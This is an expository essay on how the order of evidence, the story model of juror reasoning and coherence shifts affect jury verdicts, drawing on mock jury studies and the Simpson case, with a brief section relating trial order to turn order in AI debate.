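# Story construction, coherence and order effects in jurors' verdicts, and what they imply for turn order in AI debate

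## The order of a trial and how its effects are studied

In a jury trial, a group of ordinary citizens hears evidence from two opposed sides and decides the facts. Jury trials are used mainly in common-law countries, such as the United States and England, whose legal systems grew out of English practice. In a criminal trial, the prosecution acts for the state and tries to prove a crime, and the defence acts for the accused. Jurors do not investigate the case themselves. They listen, sometimes for weeks, while lawyers present it in a sequence that the law largely fixes, and then return a verdict of guilty or not guilty. Psychologists have asked since the 1920s whether the first or the second of two opposed arguments persuades people more, and lawyers want to know what the answer means for trials. If the sequence alone can change a verdict, one side has an advantage unrelated to the facts.

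### What the jury hears, and when

Courts differ, but the steps in California Courts' *Criminal trial overview* are typical of the United States. Lawyers for both sides first question members of the public to find twelve who can be fair. With the jury out of the room, the judge also rules on what the jurors may hear, such as whether the prosecution can mention an earlier conviction, so some disputed material never reaches the jury.

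The trial proper begins with opening statements, in which each side outlines what it expects its evidence to show. The lawyers are supposed to describe their case without arguing it. The defence can also postpone its opening statement until later in the trial, according to Tehama County's *Fundamentals of a Jury Trial*, a guide from northern California. The jury may then hear all the prosecution's witnesses having heard only the prosecution's outline.

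The prosecution presents its case next because it carries the burden of proof. It must prove each charge beyond reasonable doubt, and the accused need prove nothing. The prosecution calls its witnesses one at a time. After each has answered the prosecutor's questions, the defence lawyer can cross-examine, which means questioning the other side's witness, usually to expose gaps or mistakes. Jurors therefore seldom hear one side's evidence without challenges from the other. When the prosecution has finished, the defence may call its own witnesses, whom the prosecutor can cross-examine. The defence need not call any witnesses. The accused has a right to stay silent, and the jury must not treat silence as a sign of guilt. If the defence does present evidence, the prosecution can call more witnesses in response.

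In closing arguments, the lawyers argue openly for a verdict. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania's *Handbook for Trial Jurors* describes the chief purpose of these arguments as putting the evidence into a logical and comprehensible order. This helps because each witness usually knows only part of what happened. But the lawyers' opening and closing statements are not themselves evidence. In federal criminal trials, the government argues first, the defence argues next, and the government then rebuts, under the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure's *Rule 29.1. Closing Argument* (2015).

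Typically the judge instructs the jury on the law, including the legal definition of the crime, only after all this. Jurors may therefore hear every witness before learning exactly which legal question they must use the testimony to answer. The jurors then deliberate, meaning they discuss the case in private and vote. In California all twelve must agree on each charge. If they cannot, the judge can declare a mistrial, and the prosecutor may try the case again.

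Until they deliberate, jurors should not discuss the case even among themselves. The federal handbook also advises them not to try to make up their minds until they have heard all the evidence and the judge's instructions, because people who have reached a preliminary conclusion "hesitate to change their views". Experiments can test whether anyone can listen to a case for a week without starting to favor one side.

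### Three things called order

Lawyers and psychologists use the word "order" for three arrangements that can change independently of one another.

In a criminal trial the prosecution goes first, because the defence has nothing to answer until the prosecution has spoken. The lawyers cannot simply agree to swap the order.

Each side also decides how to arrange its own evidence. A prosecutor chooses whether the eyewitness comes before the pathologist, whether to start or finish with the strongest witness, and whether to call witnesses in the chronological order of events. The law mostly leaves this to the lawyers, with some exceptions. In England, for example, a defendant who wants to testify must do so before calling any other witness, unless the court permits otherwise, according to a note in *The Criminal Procedure Rules 2020* (2020).

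The side that goes second does not always speak last. In a federal trial in the United States, the prosecution speaks both first and last. Under the 2020 English rules, which a consolidated set replaced in October 2025, the prosecution opened and the defence spoke last. Anyone who claims that "going first" is an advantage therefore has to say whether they mean prosecution before defence, a strong witness before a weak one, or the first closing argument before the second.

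### Primacy, recency and the last word

A *primacy effect* occurs when material weighs more in a judgment if it comes earlier than if it comes later. A *recency effect* is the reverse. If the prosecution goes first and wins, that does not by itself show primacy, because the prosecution may simply have had the better evidence. Lawson (1968), in *Order of Presentation as a Factor in Jury Persuasion*, therefore framed the question in terms of two equally persuasive messages and asked whether order should be expected to matter under courtroom conditions.

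Neither definition includes a cause. Later material might weigh more because it is fresher in jurors' memory, while earlier material might weigh more because their attention fades or because a first impression affects how they interpret what follows.

The *last-word advantage* is the gain that a side gets from speaking last. It is easy to confuse with recency because both favour whoever finishes, but recency is only one possible source of the gain. The other is that nobody can answer the final speaker. If jurors had perfect memories and gave every statement the same weight wherever it fell, there would be no recency effect, but the final speaker would still have heard everything the opponent had to say before choosing a reply, and could still make a claim that the opponent had no chance to correct. If two lawyers instead recorded their closing arguments in separate rooms and jurors heard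 the recordings one after the other, the second might well gain from recency, even though it could not reply to the first.

The legal reasoning about closing arguments relies heavily on the chance to reply. The advisory committee behind Rule 29.1 argued that a defendant should know the prosecution's actual arguments before deciding whether and how to answer them. An appeal in a drugs case separates this chance to reply from the advantage of speaking last. According to Justia's *United States v. Smith* (2020), a trial judge let the government skip its initial closing argument and keep its rebuttal. The government would have spoken last in the normal order too, so the change can hardly have given it any extra advantage from recency. But the defendant lost the chance to hear the government's argument before responding. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the judge had violated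 the rule but affirmed the conviction.

Being able to reply can matter even to perfectly rational people. In *The Order of Presentation in Trials*, D'Agostino and Seidmann (2021) used game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, to analyse a trial in which witnesses cannot lie and both sides can call the same ones. A litigant in this model may prefer to present second, but never first. Players in this kind of model do not forget what they have heard, so a preference for going second cannot come from fading memory.

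In *Why Should the Prosecutor Get the Last Word?* (2000), the law professor John B. Mitchell also kept the two apart, placing the research on recency under the psychology of jurors and the techniques of rebuttal under the advocate's rhetorical options. In *Suggest Change to Fed. R. Civ. P. 29.1*, Kerzetski (2020) sent the article to the federal rules committee with a request to abolish the government's rebuttal.

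### Why order should not matter, and when it can

Suppose a juror wants to work out how likely it is that the accused is guilty, and two pieces of evidence, A and B, bear on the question. Probability theory has a standard recipe for this, Bayes' rule. The juror starts with some odds of guilt and multiplies them by a *likelihood ratio* for each piece of evidence, which is how many times more probable that evidence would be if the accused were guilty than if the accused were innocent:

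odds after A and B = starting odds × ratio for A × ratio for B

If the starting odds of guilt are 1 to 4, an eyewitness identification is six times as probable if the accused is guilty as if innocent, and alibi evidence is half as probable, the odds become 1/4 × 6 × 1/2 = 3/4, or about a 43% chance of guilt. A product does not depend on the order of its factors, so a juror who hears the alibi first also ends at 43%. The numbers are invented, and courts do not ask jurors to calculate this way, but the argument does not need the numbers. Two juries that hear the same evidence in different orders have the same information, and it is hard to see why they should reach different verdicts.

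The formula assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent once we know whether the accused is guilty, so that learning one gives no hint about the other. Evidence in real trials often doesn't meet this assumption. Suppose the accused's fingerprint is on the knife. By itself, the print might be ten times as probable if the accused is guilty as if they are innocent. A housemate then testifies that the accused cooked with that knife every day. This testimony alone favors neither guilt nor innocence, so its ratio is 1. But together the two items prove almost nothing, because a daily user's print would be on the knife in any case.

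A juror who hears the housemate first will give the fingerprint a ratio of about 1. A juror who hears about the fingerprint first has to go back and undo its effect by giving the housemate's testimony a ratio of one tenth, since an innocent person whose print is on the knife very probably has some everyday reason for it. If both jurors do this properly, they reach the same combined ratio, because 10 × 1/10 equals 1 × 1. But a juror who fixes a weight for each item on arrival and never revisits it ends with a combined ratio of 10 if the fingerprint comes first and 1 if the housemate does. This is the main exception to the rule that order should not matter. When the meaning of one item depends on another, order affects any listener who cannot or does not reinterpret what came before.

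The position of an item of evidence can change what it shows, even to a listener who makes no mistakes. A defendant who testifies after the other defence witnesses can fit the account to theirs, so the same words deserve less trust than if they had come first. This is one plausible reason for the English requirement that defendants testify before their own witnesses. A difference between the judgments reached under two orders is therefore not always a bias. To demonstrate an error, a researcher has to show that the items meant the same thing in both orders.

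### The mock jury study

Real trials are poor material for studying the effects of order. The prosecution nearly always goes first, so there is little to compare, and where the order does vary, the cases differ in other ways too. UNC School of Government's *Who Goes Last?* (2018) explains that in North Carolina the defence gets the final argument only if it has offered no evidence. Comparing verdicts there by who spoke last would therefore also mean comparing trials without defence evidence to trials with it. Researchers also generally cannot watch juries deliberate, and jurors interviewed afterwards may misremember.

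Most of the evidence therefore comes from mock jury studies, in which volunteers judge a simulated or reconstructed case. A researcher prepares a case as a transcript, a recording or a film, makes versions that present the same evidence in different orders, and assigns each volunteer to one version at random. Volunteers bring different attitudes to the case. Someone who has had bad experiences with the police may doubt police witnesses, for example. Random assignment spreads these differences evenly across the versions on average, so the order of the evidence is the only systematic difference between them. A study finds a primacy effect if more volunteers convict when the prosecution's evidence comes first, and a recency effect if more convict when it comes last.

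Researchers usually measure some mix of volunteers' verdicts, their ratings of how likely guilt is, often from 0 to 100, and their confidence in the verdict. Courts care about the verdict, but it can miss changes in belief, since a volunteer who moves from 55% to 80% sure of guilt may vote the same way throughout. Some studies combine verdict and confidence into a single score that runs from a confident acquittal to a confident conviction. Ratings and combined scores pick up smaller effects than verdicts do, but a shift of a few points on a scale may never change a vote.

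Troop (2023), in *Jury Decision-Making*, an introduction for the Open University, recommends repeating such experiments because random noise can dominate the results of a small sample. If two groups of 50 volunteers each have an underlying conviction rate of 50%, their observed rates will still differ by ten percentage points or more roughly a third of the time. A single small study is therefore weak evidence about whether order affects verdicts, whether it reports a ten-point effect or none.

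The standard criticisms of the method are fair. Many of the volunteers are university students, who are younger than most jurors and more used to absorbing written material for a test. Many of the cases are short written summaries that take minutes to read, whereas a real juror listens for days, gets tired, goes home and comes back. This difference matters especially for order effects, since fatigue and forgetting are among their possible causes. Volunteers often give individual judgments without deliberating, although a real verdict comes from a group that may correct its members' errors or make them worse. Their verdicts also have no consequences for a defendant. Experimenters tend to write evenly balanced cases, because order can have little effect when the evidence is overwhelming, so their results may apply better to close trials than to ordinary ones.

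Some experiments are also not much like trials. D. C. Pennington argued in *Witnesses and Their Testimony* (1982) that earlier work on order in legal settings had not simulated courtroom protocol adequately. His own experiment kept the structure of a criminal trial and varied the order of witnesses and testimony within it. (He is a different person from Nancy Pennington, who developed the story model of jurors' reasoning with Reid Hastie.) A study that just gives volunteers a block of prosecution facts and a block of defence facts leaves out the opening statements, cross-examination and closing arguments, any of which might strengthen or cancel an order effect. Mock jury studies can show that order changes a judgment when everything else stays the same, but they are much less able to show how often it changes a verdict in a real court.

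### AI debate

A similar choice about sequence comes up in AI debate, a method that AI safety researchers are developing to supervise AI systems on questions too hard for the supervisor to check alone. Two AI systems argue for opposed answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than they do, either a person or another AI model, reads the arguments and picks an answer. Researchers hope that each debater will expose the other's errors, so that the judge can choose correctly without the expertise to work out the answer alone. Like a juror, the judge depends on what two partisans choose to present. Courts inherited most of their procedure, but the designers of a debate must choose whether the debaters write in turn, so that the second can answer the first, or at the same time, so that neither sees the other's argument. They must also decide whose argument comes first in the judge's transcript,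 since one has to appear above the other.

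## How jurors build a story from the evidence

A real trial can contain hundreds of items of evidence that change one another's meaning, as the fingerprint and the housemate's testimony do, so they are hard to weigh one at a time. In *Explanation-Based Decision Making*, Pennington and Hastie (1987) argued that jurors instead build an account of what happened, in which people want things and act to get them, and judge the case by that account rather than by the raw testimony. Troop calls this theory, the story model, the most popular psychological theory of jury decisions.

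In their 1996 essay *The O.J. Simpson Stories*, Hastie and Pennington contrast the story model with what the psychologist Lola Lopes named the "Meter Model". In the Meter Model, each piece of evidence moves a kind of mental needle towards guilt or innocence, and the juror could report its position at any moment. In the story model, a juror halfway through a trial has no such needle, only fragments and perhaps two half-built accounts. Order can therefore matter in the Meter Model only through how strongly an item pushes the needle when it arrives. In the story model, it also matters whether the item arrives next to the events that explain it.

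### From testimony to verdict

The model has three stages. In the first, the juror constructs a story from the testimony they believe, their knowledge of similar events, and their expectations about what a complete story contains. Pennington and Hastie call these expectations an *episode schema*. A complete episode has initial events, the goals those events prompt, actions, consequences, and the accompanying physical or mental states. Any of these parts can itself be an episode, so a juror's story is a set of nested episodes. The juror also uses the schema to notice what is missing. If a man leaves a bar after a threat and comes back with a knife, and no witness can say why, the juror has an action without a goal and has to supply one.

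Two jurors can fill the same gap in the evidence differently. For *Representation and Inference in Juror Reasoning*, Pennington and Hastie (1980) showed 60 people from a Boston jury pool a three-hour filmed re-enactment of a real murder trial and asked them to talk aloud about their verdicts. The defendant, Johnson, had killed a man in a fight. Earlier that day the man had threatened him in a bar, and Johnson had gone home, taken a knife and later returned. Pennington and Hastie mapped two jurors' accounts and found the same four episodes in both: the threat, Johnson at home, the knife and the return to the bar.

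One of these jurors thought that the threat had humiliated Johnson and that he fetched the knife and went back for revenge, and chose first-degree murder. The other chose self-defence. This juror thought that the threat had frightened Johnson, who meant to stay at home until a friend suggested going out for a drink, and that he took the knife in case he had to bluff his way out of trouble. Both jurors had watched the same film, but they disagreed about the links between the events, which no witness could have observed. The juror who chose murder inferred one of these links by imagining being in Johnson's place. After being threatened with a razor, this juror would have gone back to that bar only for revenge.

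In the second stage, the juror learns what the possible verdicts mean. The judge's instructions are abstract, and the juror has to absorb them after hearing them once. Pennington and Hastie hypothesize that jurors store each verdict as a list of required features linked by "and" or "or". The features cover who did it, their state of mind, the circumstances and the actions. Jurors also bring their own ideas of crimes. In *Implications of the Story Model for the Trial Judge's Behavior*, Hastie and Pennington report that many jurors associate "kidnapping" with a child, a ransom note and a money drop. Acts that are legally kidnapping but look nothing like this lead to fewer convictions.

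In the third stage, the juror compares the accepted story with the possible verdicts and looks for the one whose features it fits best. Suppose that in the story the defendant was pinned against a wall, and the self-defence instruction requires that he was unable to escape. The juror has to decide whether being pinned there meets that requirement. If the story does not establish every feature of a crime beyond reasonable doubt, the juror should default to not guilty.

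Jurors can go wrong at this stage even when they have the facts right. In one case, the self-defence instruction required the defendant to "exhaust all means to avoid combat", and jurors tried to understand it by imagining how a man who did that would have behaved. Many decided that he would never have been at the scene, and concluded that the defendant had lost his right to self-defence by being there. Hastie and Pennington call this an inappropriate reading of the law.

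Trial judges, unlike jurors, know the law before the first witness speaks. Hastie and Pennington watched four judges work through two of the same cases. The judges looked for evidence on the elements of the likely verdicts as they listened. At the end, they tended to compare the case with earlier ones they remembered and seldom went through a list of features. Four judges are too few to establish that judges and jurors differ, but someone who knows the question in advance would plausibly listen differently.

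### What makes one story win

A juror may construct several stories. Hastie and Pennington propose that a set of *certainty principles* determines which one the juror accepts and how confidently.

*Coverage* is the extent to which the story accounts for the evidence. A story that leaves a lot of testimony unexplained is less acceptable.

*Coherence* has three components. A story is *consistent* if it doesn't contradict itself or evidence that the juror believes. It is *plausible* if it resembles what the juror thinks usually happens. It is *complete* if it has all the parts of the episode schema, including the motives and plans that connect events. A story that relies on several coincidences is less complete than one that explains the same events by people's intentions.

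*Uniqueness* is the absence of other coherent stories for the same evidence. It affects how confident the juror is in the chosen story, since a second good explanation is a reason to doubt the first, but it does not help the juror choose among stories. Confidence also depends on how well the story fits the verdict category.

In the Johnson case, the revenge account leaves out the friend's plans, so the self-defence account covers more of the evidence on that point. But the self-defence account has to explain why a frightened man went back at all. Pennington and Hastie give no rule for weighing better coverage against lower plausibility. When each of two stories is better on a different principle, the model does not determine which one a juror will accept, and a researcher can find out only by asking the juror.

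None of the components of coherence is a direct test of truth. A careful liar can produce a consistent, plausible and complete story, whereas honest witnesses often contradict each other on details. Hastie and Pennington tell judges that jurors, compared with an ideal evaluator, give too little weight to the credibility of the sources and to the strength of the chain of inference from the testimony to the conclusion. They suggest that judges' instructions emphasise both.

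### The Simpson stories

In 1995 a Los Angeles jury acquitted O.J. Simpson, a former football star, of murdering his ex-wife Nicole Brown Simpson and her friend Ronald Goldman. Nobody had witnessed the killings and the police had no weapon, so the case depended heavily on DNA analysis of bloodstains. Hastie and Pennington applied their story model to the verdict, using the lawyers' closing arguments and what jurors said afterwards.

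The prosecution told a single story in chronological order. Years of domestic violence and frustration had built up Simpson's rage, and quarrels on the day of the killings turned it into a decision to kill. He parted from his house guest at 9:36 p.m., drove about six minutes to his ex-wife's home, waited, and stabbed both victims at about 10:15. He lost a glove and left traces of his own blood there. At 10:53 he was back at his house, where he bumped into an air conditioner and dropped the matching glove. A limousine driver saw him go in at 10:54, and Simpson came out at 11:01 with his luggage for a flight to Chicago. This story has every part of the schema, from the provocations and the goal to the actions and their consequences.

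The defence had four stories. In Simpson's own, he had been at home chipping golf balls and packing. In the second, professional killers with links to drug dealing had committed the murders. In the third, police officers had decided at once that Simpson was guilty, and a detective whom the defence portrayed as a racist had planted blood and other evidence. In the fourth, poorly trained technicians had contaminated the samples.

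Hastie and Pennington think that the two stories about the investigation mattered most to the verdict. Each could explain much of the physical evidence without Simpson having killed anyone. A DNA match is strong evidence of whose blood is on a sock but gives little indication of how it got there, so the prosecution's strongest evidence was less useful for choosing between its story and the defence's. Under the certainty principles, the prosecution's story was no longer unique.

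The prosecution's story also lost coherence. Defence lawyers pointed out conflicts between officers' accounts of the search of Simpson's house and between technicians' accounts of how they collected the samples. Hastie and Pennington found it implausible that Simpson could have washed, changed and packed in about six minutes. The evidence of domestic violence was meant to establish the motive, but several jurors told reporters and interviewers that they had set it aside. One said that domestic abuse belonged in a different courtroom, and another put the incidents down to drinking. For jurors who separated these incidents from the murder, the prosecution's story lacked an adequate motive.

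How plausible a story seems depends on the juror's own experience. Hastie and Pennington use this to explain why black and white Americans reacted differently to the verdict. Most black Americans had been through bad encounters with the justice system or had immediate family members who had, so a story about police misconduct was easier for them to construct and believe. Hastie and Pennington expected that a jury with more white members would have been more likely to convict. They did not call the difference a prejudice, because nobody knows how often police misconduct occurs or, therefore, which group's expectations are more accurate.

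Some jurors said they believed Simpson was involved in some way but acquitted him anyway. This fits the third stage, in which a juror who thinks the prosecution's story is probably right, but finds important parts of it vague or missing, should return the default verdict.

Hastie and Pennington describe the analysis as speculative and after the fact, but say the model would have predicted the verdict if they had known enough about the jurors. They compare themselves to a physicist who cannot say whether a thrown goblet will shatter without knowing the glass, the wall and the force of the throw. This is a reasonable defence of the theory's failure to forecast the verdict, but it is not evidence for the theory. The jurors made their remarks after the acquittal, when they had good reason to give a tidy account of it. To test the model, researchers need to know what story a juror has in mind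 and whether it came before or after the verdict.

### Which comes first, the story or the verdict?

The early studies could show only a correlation between jurors' stories and their verdicts. Pennington and Hastie (1986), in *Evidence Evaluation in Complex Decision Making*, recruited people from jury pools, showed them a filmed murder trial, and interviewed them at length about their individual verdicts. The jurors had organised the evidence as a story rather than a list of points for and against. Those who chose different verdicts had different stories about what the defendant had done and why, but they did not differ systematically in how they understood the verdict categories or applied the standard of proof.

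Asking people to explain a decision may prompt them to produce a story that they did not use to make it. Pennington and Hastie avoided this problem in a 1988 study by testing memory. According to OnFiction, a site on the psychology of fiction, participants read 119 statements from the Johnson case, gave a verdict, and then took an unexpected memory test. Those who had voted guilty recognised more of the statements from the prosecution's story, and also claimed to recognise statements that followed from that story but had never been in the evidence. Those who had voted not guilty did the same with the defence's story. The false memories are the more informative result, since a person who had stored only the testimony would have no reason to falsely recognise one side's inferences more often than the other's.

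The memory test still came after the verdict, so someone could have decided first and then built a coherent story to justify the decision. Pennington and Hastie raised this objection themselves in their 1987 paper. To answer it, they had to change the story and see whether the verdict changed.

They did this by varying how easy each side's story was to construct. They prepared a recorded summary of the Johnson trial with 50 statements for the prosecution and 50 for the defence. In *story order*, a side's statements followed the order in which the events had happened. In *witness order*, they followed the sequence in which witnesses had given them at the original trial, so that the listener had to rearrange them. Each side's evidence came in one order or the other, which makes four versions, and 130 college students listened to the recording. The judge's instructions on the tape told them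 to choose between murder and not guilty. The prosecution's evidence always came first. The percentage who voted guilty was as follows:

| | Defence in story order | Defence in witness order |
|---|---|---|
| **Prosecution in story order** | 59% | 78% |
| **Prosecution in witness order** | 31% | 63% |

The same hundred statements produced a conviction rate of 78% when only the prosecution's evidence was in story order and 31% when only the defence's was. If the groups were about equal in size, each had only 32 or 33 people, so any one rate could easily be off by ten points or more. But a gap of 47 points is far larger than chance would plausibly produce. When both sides had the same kind of order, the rates were 59% and 63%, a difference small enough to be chance. Pennington and Hastie found that two separate effects, one for each side's order, were enough to account for all four rates.

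Students also rated evidence as stronger when it was presented in story order. Their rating of one side depended on the order of the other side's evidence too, as one would expect if they were comparing two stories.

Students who heard both sides in story order were more confident than the rest, whichever verdict they chose. By the uniqueness principle, they should have been unsure which story was right, because they could easily build both. Pennington and Hastie say that they had not predicted the higher confidence, and they take it as further evidence that the strength of the alternative story matters. It does seem to matter, but by raising confidence, which is the opposite of what uniqueness implies. Perhaps two clear accounts are easier to compare than two muddled ones, and people are surer of a choice after a clear comparison, but that would be an addition to the model.

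*The Role of "Stories" in Civil Jury Judgments* (Hastie, 1999) credits this experiment to the 1988 article, but *What's the story?* (Hastie, 2008) credits it to a 1992 article. The 1988 credit is correct. The 1987 conference paper already reports all four rates, and OnFiction's summary of the 1988 article gives the same 78% and 31% for its second experiment.

The 1992 article contains a different experiment that deals with another weakness. Story order might change verdicts merely by making one side's evidence easier to remember. In the first experiment of that article, Pennington and Hastie again varied how easily people could construct stories, and again verdicts changed, as did the effect of evidence about witnesses' credibility. Memory for the evidence was the same in every condition. So the students did not convict more often just because they remembered more of the prosecution's case.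 (Two further experiments in the article showed that people who must give a judgment after each block of evidence behave more like Lopes's meter.)

Together, these experiments are good evidence that stories are more than justifications. Decisions differed between groups that heard the same statements, and a justification made up after the decision could not have caused that difference. The experiments cannot rule out that a leaning towards one verdict also shapes the story, because a juror may interpret the remaining evidence to fit the verdict they have started to favour. Psychologists call this a coherence shift, and it is compatible with the story model.

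The experiment also cannot show whether going first is an advantage, because the prosecution always went first. It shows that a side gains by arranging its own evidence chronologically, at least if its opponent does not. The 47-point gap probably overstates what a trial lawyer could achieve by calling witnesses in a better order. Each witness normally testifies once, about whatever that witness knows, and a lawyer usually cannot interleave sentences from different witnesses' testimony as the experimenters did.

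### When only one side tells a story

Many defendants offer no story of their own. Their lawyers attack the prosecution's account and argue that what is left is not enough to convict. Hastie explains how the story model can accommodate such cases. The juror constructs one story, and confidence in the verdict depends on how coherent that story is and how well it fits the crime. It is harder to say what happens when the defence offers a poor story.

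McKenzie, Lee and Chen (2002), in *When negative evidence increases confidence*, ran four experiments on people who heard two sides of a dispute. They used cases that people judged weakly supportive of one side when heard alone. When such a case followed the opponent's, it often made people more confident that the opponent was right. The stronger the opponent's case, the more likely this was. Under Bayes' rule, even weak evidence for the second side should lower confidence in the first. For example, if the odds of guilt are 3 to 1 and the defence's evidence is slightly more probable if the accused is innocent, with a likelihood ratio of 0.8, the odds should fall to 2.4 to 1.

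McKenzie and his co-authors propose that people judge a case against a demanding standard, so a case that gives a side a little support can still count against it by falling short. This may be rational. A juror could reason that the defence would have used a better explanation if it had one, and so treat a weak story as evidence against the defence. A defence that offers no story gives the juror less basis for this inference.

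It is less certain how far this applies to verdicts. Hastie cites the four experiments for the claim that a weak defence story produces more guilty verdicts than no defence story, although their published summary describes changes in confidence. Data from his own laboratory, in his 1999 article, point the same way. After a weak defence story, 48% to 54% of mock jurors convicted, compared with 42% to 45% after none. The difference was not statistically reliable, so the data do not show that a weak story hurts the defence, but they give no sign that it helps.

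### How much of the model each juror uses

Pennington and Hastie developed the model on criminal cases, in which someone usually acts with a motive that a juror can imagine. Civil cases against companies are a harder test. In Hastie's 1999 study, 20 psychology students each read about one of several real disputes in which a private citizen had sued a large corporation, such as a boat manufacturer whose inadequate recall had preceded four drownings. They decided whether the company was liable for punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation to punish the defendant. The students then thought aloud about their decisions, and three assistants classified what they said.

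Fifteen of the 20 students relied mainly on a chronological narrative. Three organised their thinking around the legal requirements, and the assistants could not classify the other two. The students even supplied motives for the corporations, and among those who found a company liable, the most common was greed.

Fifteen out of 20 is a clear majority, but the sample is very small and the procedure may have inflated the figure. The students could see the judge's instructions while deciding on a verdict but not while describing how they had decided, and it is easier to retell events from memory than to recite a legal test. People also naturally answer a question about a case by saying what happened. But the students had only the case materials to work from, and nobody had given them a summary story to repeat.

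The jurors were much less thorough with the law. Hastie went through the legal requirements with them one at a time, which he suspects made them overstate what they had considered. Seventeen of the 20 said they had considered whether the danger actually came about, but only six had considered whether the company's conduct was a gross departure from ordinary care. Only one had fully considered every requirement. An earlier study with citizens from the Denver area also found that most mock jurors fell well short of the complete process. Hastie concludes that the model is a framework and that a typical juror carries out only some parts of it.

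Hastie and Pennington concede similar limits in criminal trials. Almost all the mock jurors they drew from jury pools reasoned through explanations, but a few skipped some of the steps. The researchers had not studied cases likely to arouse strong prejudice or emotion, such as extremely violent or racially charged crimes, where a juror might go straight from a feeling about the defendant to a verdict.

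Jurors also differ in how many stories they consider. *How Well Do Jurors Reason?*, a 1994 study in *Psychological Science*, examined these differences. Jurors ranged from those who selected evidence to construct one story, without acknowledging conflicting evidence or other possibilities, to those who constructed several and checked each against the evidence and the other stories. Jurors who considered only one story chose more extreme verdicts and were very certain of them. A simple explanation, based on the uniqueness principle, is that a juror who never constructs a second story has no competing story to lower confidence in the first.

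## How a leaning changes the way evidence is read

Pennington and Hastie showed that giving jurors a clearer story can change their verdict. Beginning to favour a verdict may also change how a juror sees the evidence. Bayes' rule does not allow for this, because the odds of guilt do not affect the strength of an item of evidence. Holyoak and Simon (1999) argued in *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction* that people facing an ambiguous case reason in both directions at once, from evidence to verdict and from verdict to evidence.

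In their theory, *parallel constraint satisfaction*, a case is a set of beliefs that support or contradict one another, and the person adjusts all of them together until they fit. *Coherence* here means how well the whole set fits, whereas in the story model it describes a single narrative.

### A network small enough to work by hand

Holyoak and Simon simulated the process with a variant of ECHO, a program that Thagard (1989) described in *Explanatory coherence* and applied to more than a dozen scientific and legal cases. Each belief is a node with an *activation* between −1 (rejected) and 1 (accepted). Links between nodes have positive weights if the beliefs support each other and negative weights if they conflict. Every link works in both directions.

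The program updates all the nodes in repeated cycles. In each cycle a node's *net input* is the sum, over its links, of the link's weight times the activation of the node at the other end. The usual rule is then:

- if the net input is positive, new activation = old activation × (1 − decay) + net input × (1 − old activation)
- if the net input is negative, new activation = old activation × (1 − decay) + net input × (1 + old activation)

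Decay moves every node's activation towards 0 unless input from its links counteracts it, and the last factor in each line keeps activations between −1 and 1. The network has settled when another cycle changes no activation. Each activation then equals its net input divided by the sum of that input's absolute value and the decay.

Suppose a man is accused of burglary. An eyewitness says he was at the house, a friend says he was with her, and he left town the next morning. Nobody has said why he left. The network has two verdict nodes, "guilty" and "not guilty", and three evidence nodes: "the eyewitness is right", "the friend is right" and "he left town to escape". If the last evidence node goes negative, the juror thinks he left for some ordinary reason.

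The two verdicts conflict, with a weight of −0.2. The eyewitness supports "guilty" and the friend supports "not guilty", each with a weight of 0.1. Escape supports "guilty" at 0.1 and conflicts with "not guilty" at −0.1. Witnesses also get some support from outside the network, because the juror has a view of how far to trust people like them. The eyewitness gets 0.1 and the friend 0.05. Escape gets nothing, since the evidence doesn't favour either reading of the trip. The decay is 0.1. (Holyoak and Simon also used 0.1 for the support between an argument and a verdict and −0.2 for the conflict between verdicts. The other numbers are invented, and so is the conflict between escape and "not guilty".)

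Before the juror connects the evidence to a verdict, the eyewitness settles at 0.1/(0.1 + 0.1) = 0.50, the friend at 0.05/(0.05 + 0.1) = 0.33, and escape at 0. Now connect them. In the first cycle "guilty" receives 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.05 and "not guilty" receives 0.1 × 0.33 = 0.033. In the second cycle each verdict also pushes the other down, so "guilty" receives 0.05 − 0.2 × 0.033 = 0.043 and "not guilty" receives 0.033 − 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.023. Escape gets its first push in the same cycle, 0.1 × 0.05 − 0.1 × 0.033 = 0.0017, which is tiny but positive. Both verdicts rise for four cycles. In the fifth, "not guilty" starts to fall, and the lead then feeds on itself until the network settles:

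| Belief | Judged alone | After settling |
|---|---|---|
| The eyewitness is right | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| The friend is right | 0.33 | −0.16 |
| He left town to escape | 0 | 0.58 |
| Guilty | 0 | 0.72 |
| Not guilty | 0 | −0.69 |

The juror mildly believed the friend at first but now disbelieves her and thinks the man fled, though no new evidence has come in on either point. Holyoak and Simon call a change like this a *coherence shift*.

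A juror persuaded of guilt by other evidence is right to think it likelier that the man fled and that his friend is lying or mistaken. But it is a mistake to count the flight as a further reason to convict, because the man's departure fits guilt and innocence equally well. In the settled network, the departure still gives "guilty" an input of 0.058, almost as much as the 0.063 from the eyewitness. A juror in this state would sincerely say that two pieces of evidence point to guilt.

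### Ratings that move with the verdict

To see whether people do this, Holyoak and Simon wrote a civil case with no clear answer. Jack Smith, an investor, posts a gloomy message about a software company, Quest, on an electronic bulletin board. Quest's share price collapses, the company goes bankrupt, and it sues him for libel. The two sides disagree on six points. Some are factual, such as whether the message was true and whether Smith was being vindictive. Others are about law or policy, such as whether the Internet is more like a newspaper, which libel law covers, or a telephone system, which it doesn't.

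In the first experiment, before hearing of Quest, 54 students read unrelated scenarios and rated their agreement with statements on these points from −5 to 5. They then read the case, gave a verdict as judges, and rated the same points again as arguments in the case. The verdicts split almost evenly, with 26 for Quest and 22 for Smith, excluding six students who changed sides along the way. Yet three quarters of the students rated their confidence at one of the top two levels on a five-point scale.

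On a scale where positive numbers favour Quest, students who later found for Quest averaged 0.37 before the case, and those who found for Smith averaged −0.20. After the verdict the averages were 1.42 and −1.56. The averages could have moved apart just because the case persuaded different students of different things and they voted accordingly, but the correlations are harder to explain that way. Before the case, only 2 of the 21 correlations among the six points and the verdict were significantly positive, and afterwards 20 were. If students had weighed each point on its merits and added up the results, their view of whether the message was true would have had little to do with whether they thought the Internet resembled a newspaper.

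One initial opinion did help to predict the verdict. Students who found for Quest had been much more willing to agree that the law should regulate the Internet, averaging 1.96 against −1.09 for the other students. Holyoak and Simon suggest that this opinion started the later shift, at least for some students. In their simulation, one slightly stronger prior opinion usually settles the verdict, and the assessments of every other argument then shift to fit it.

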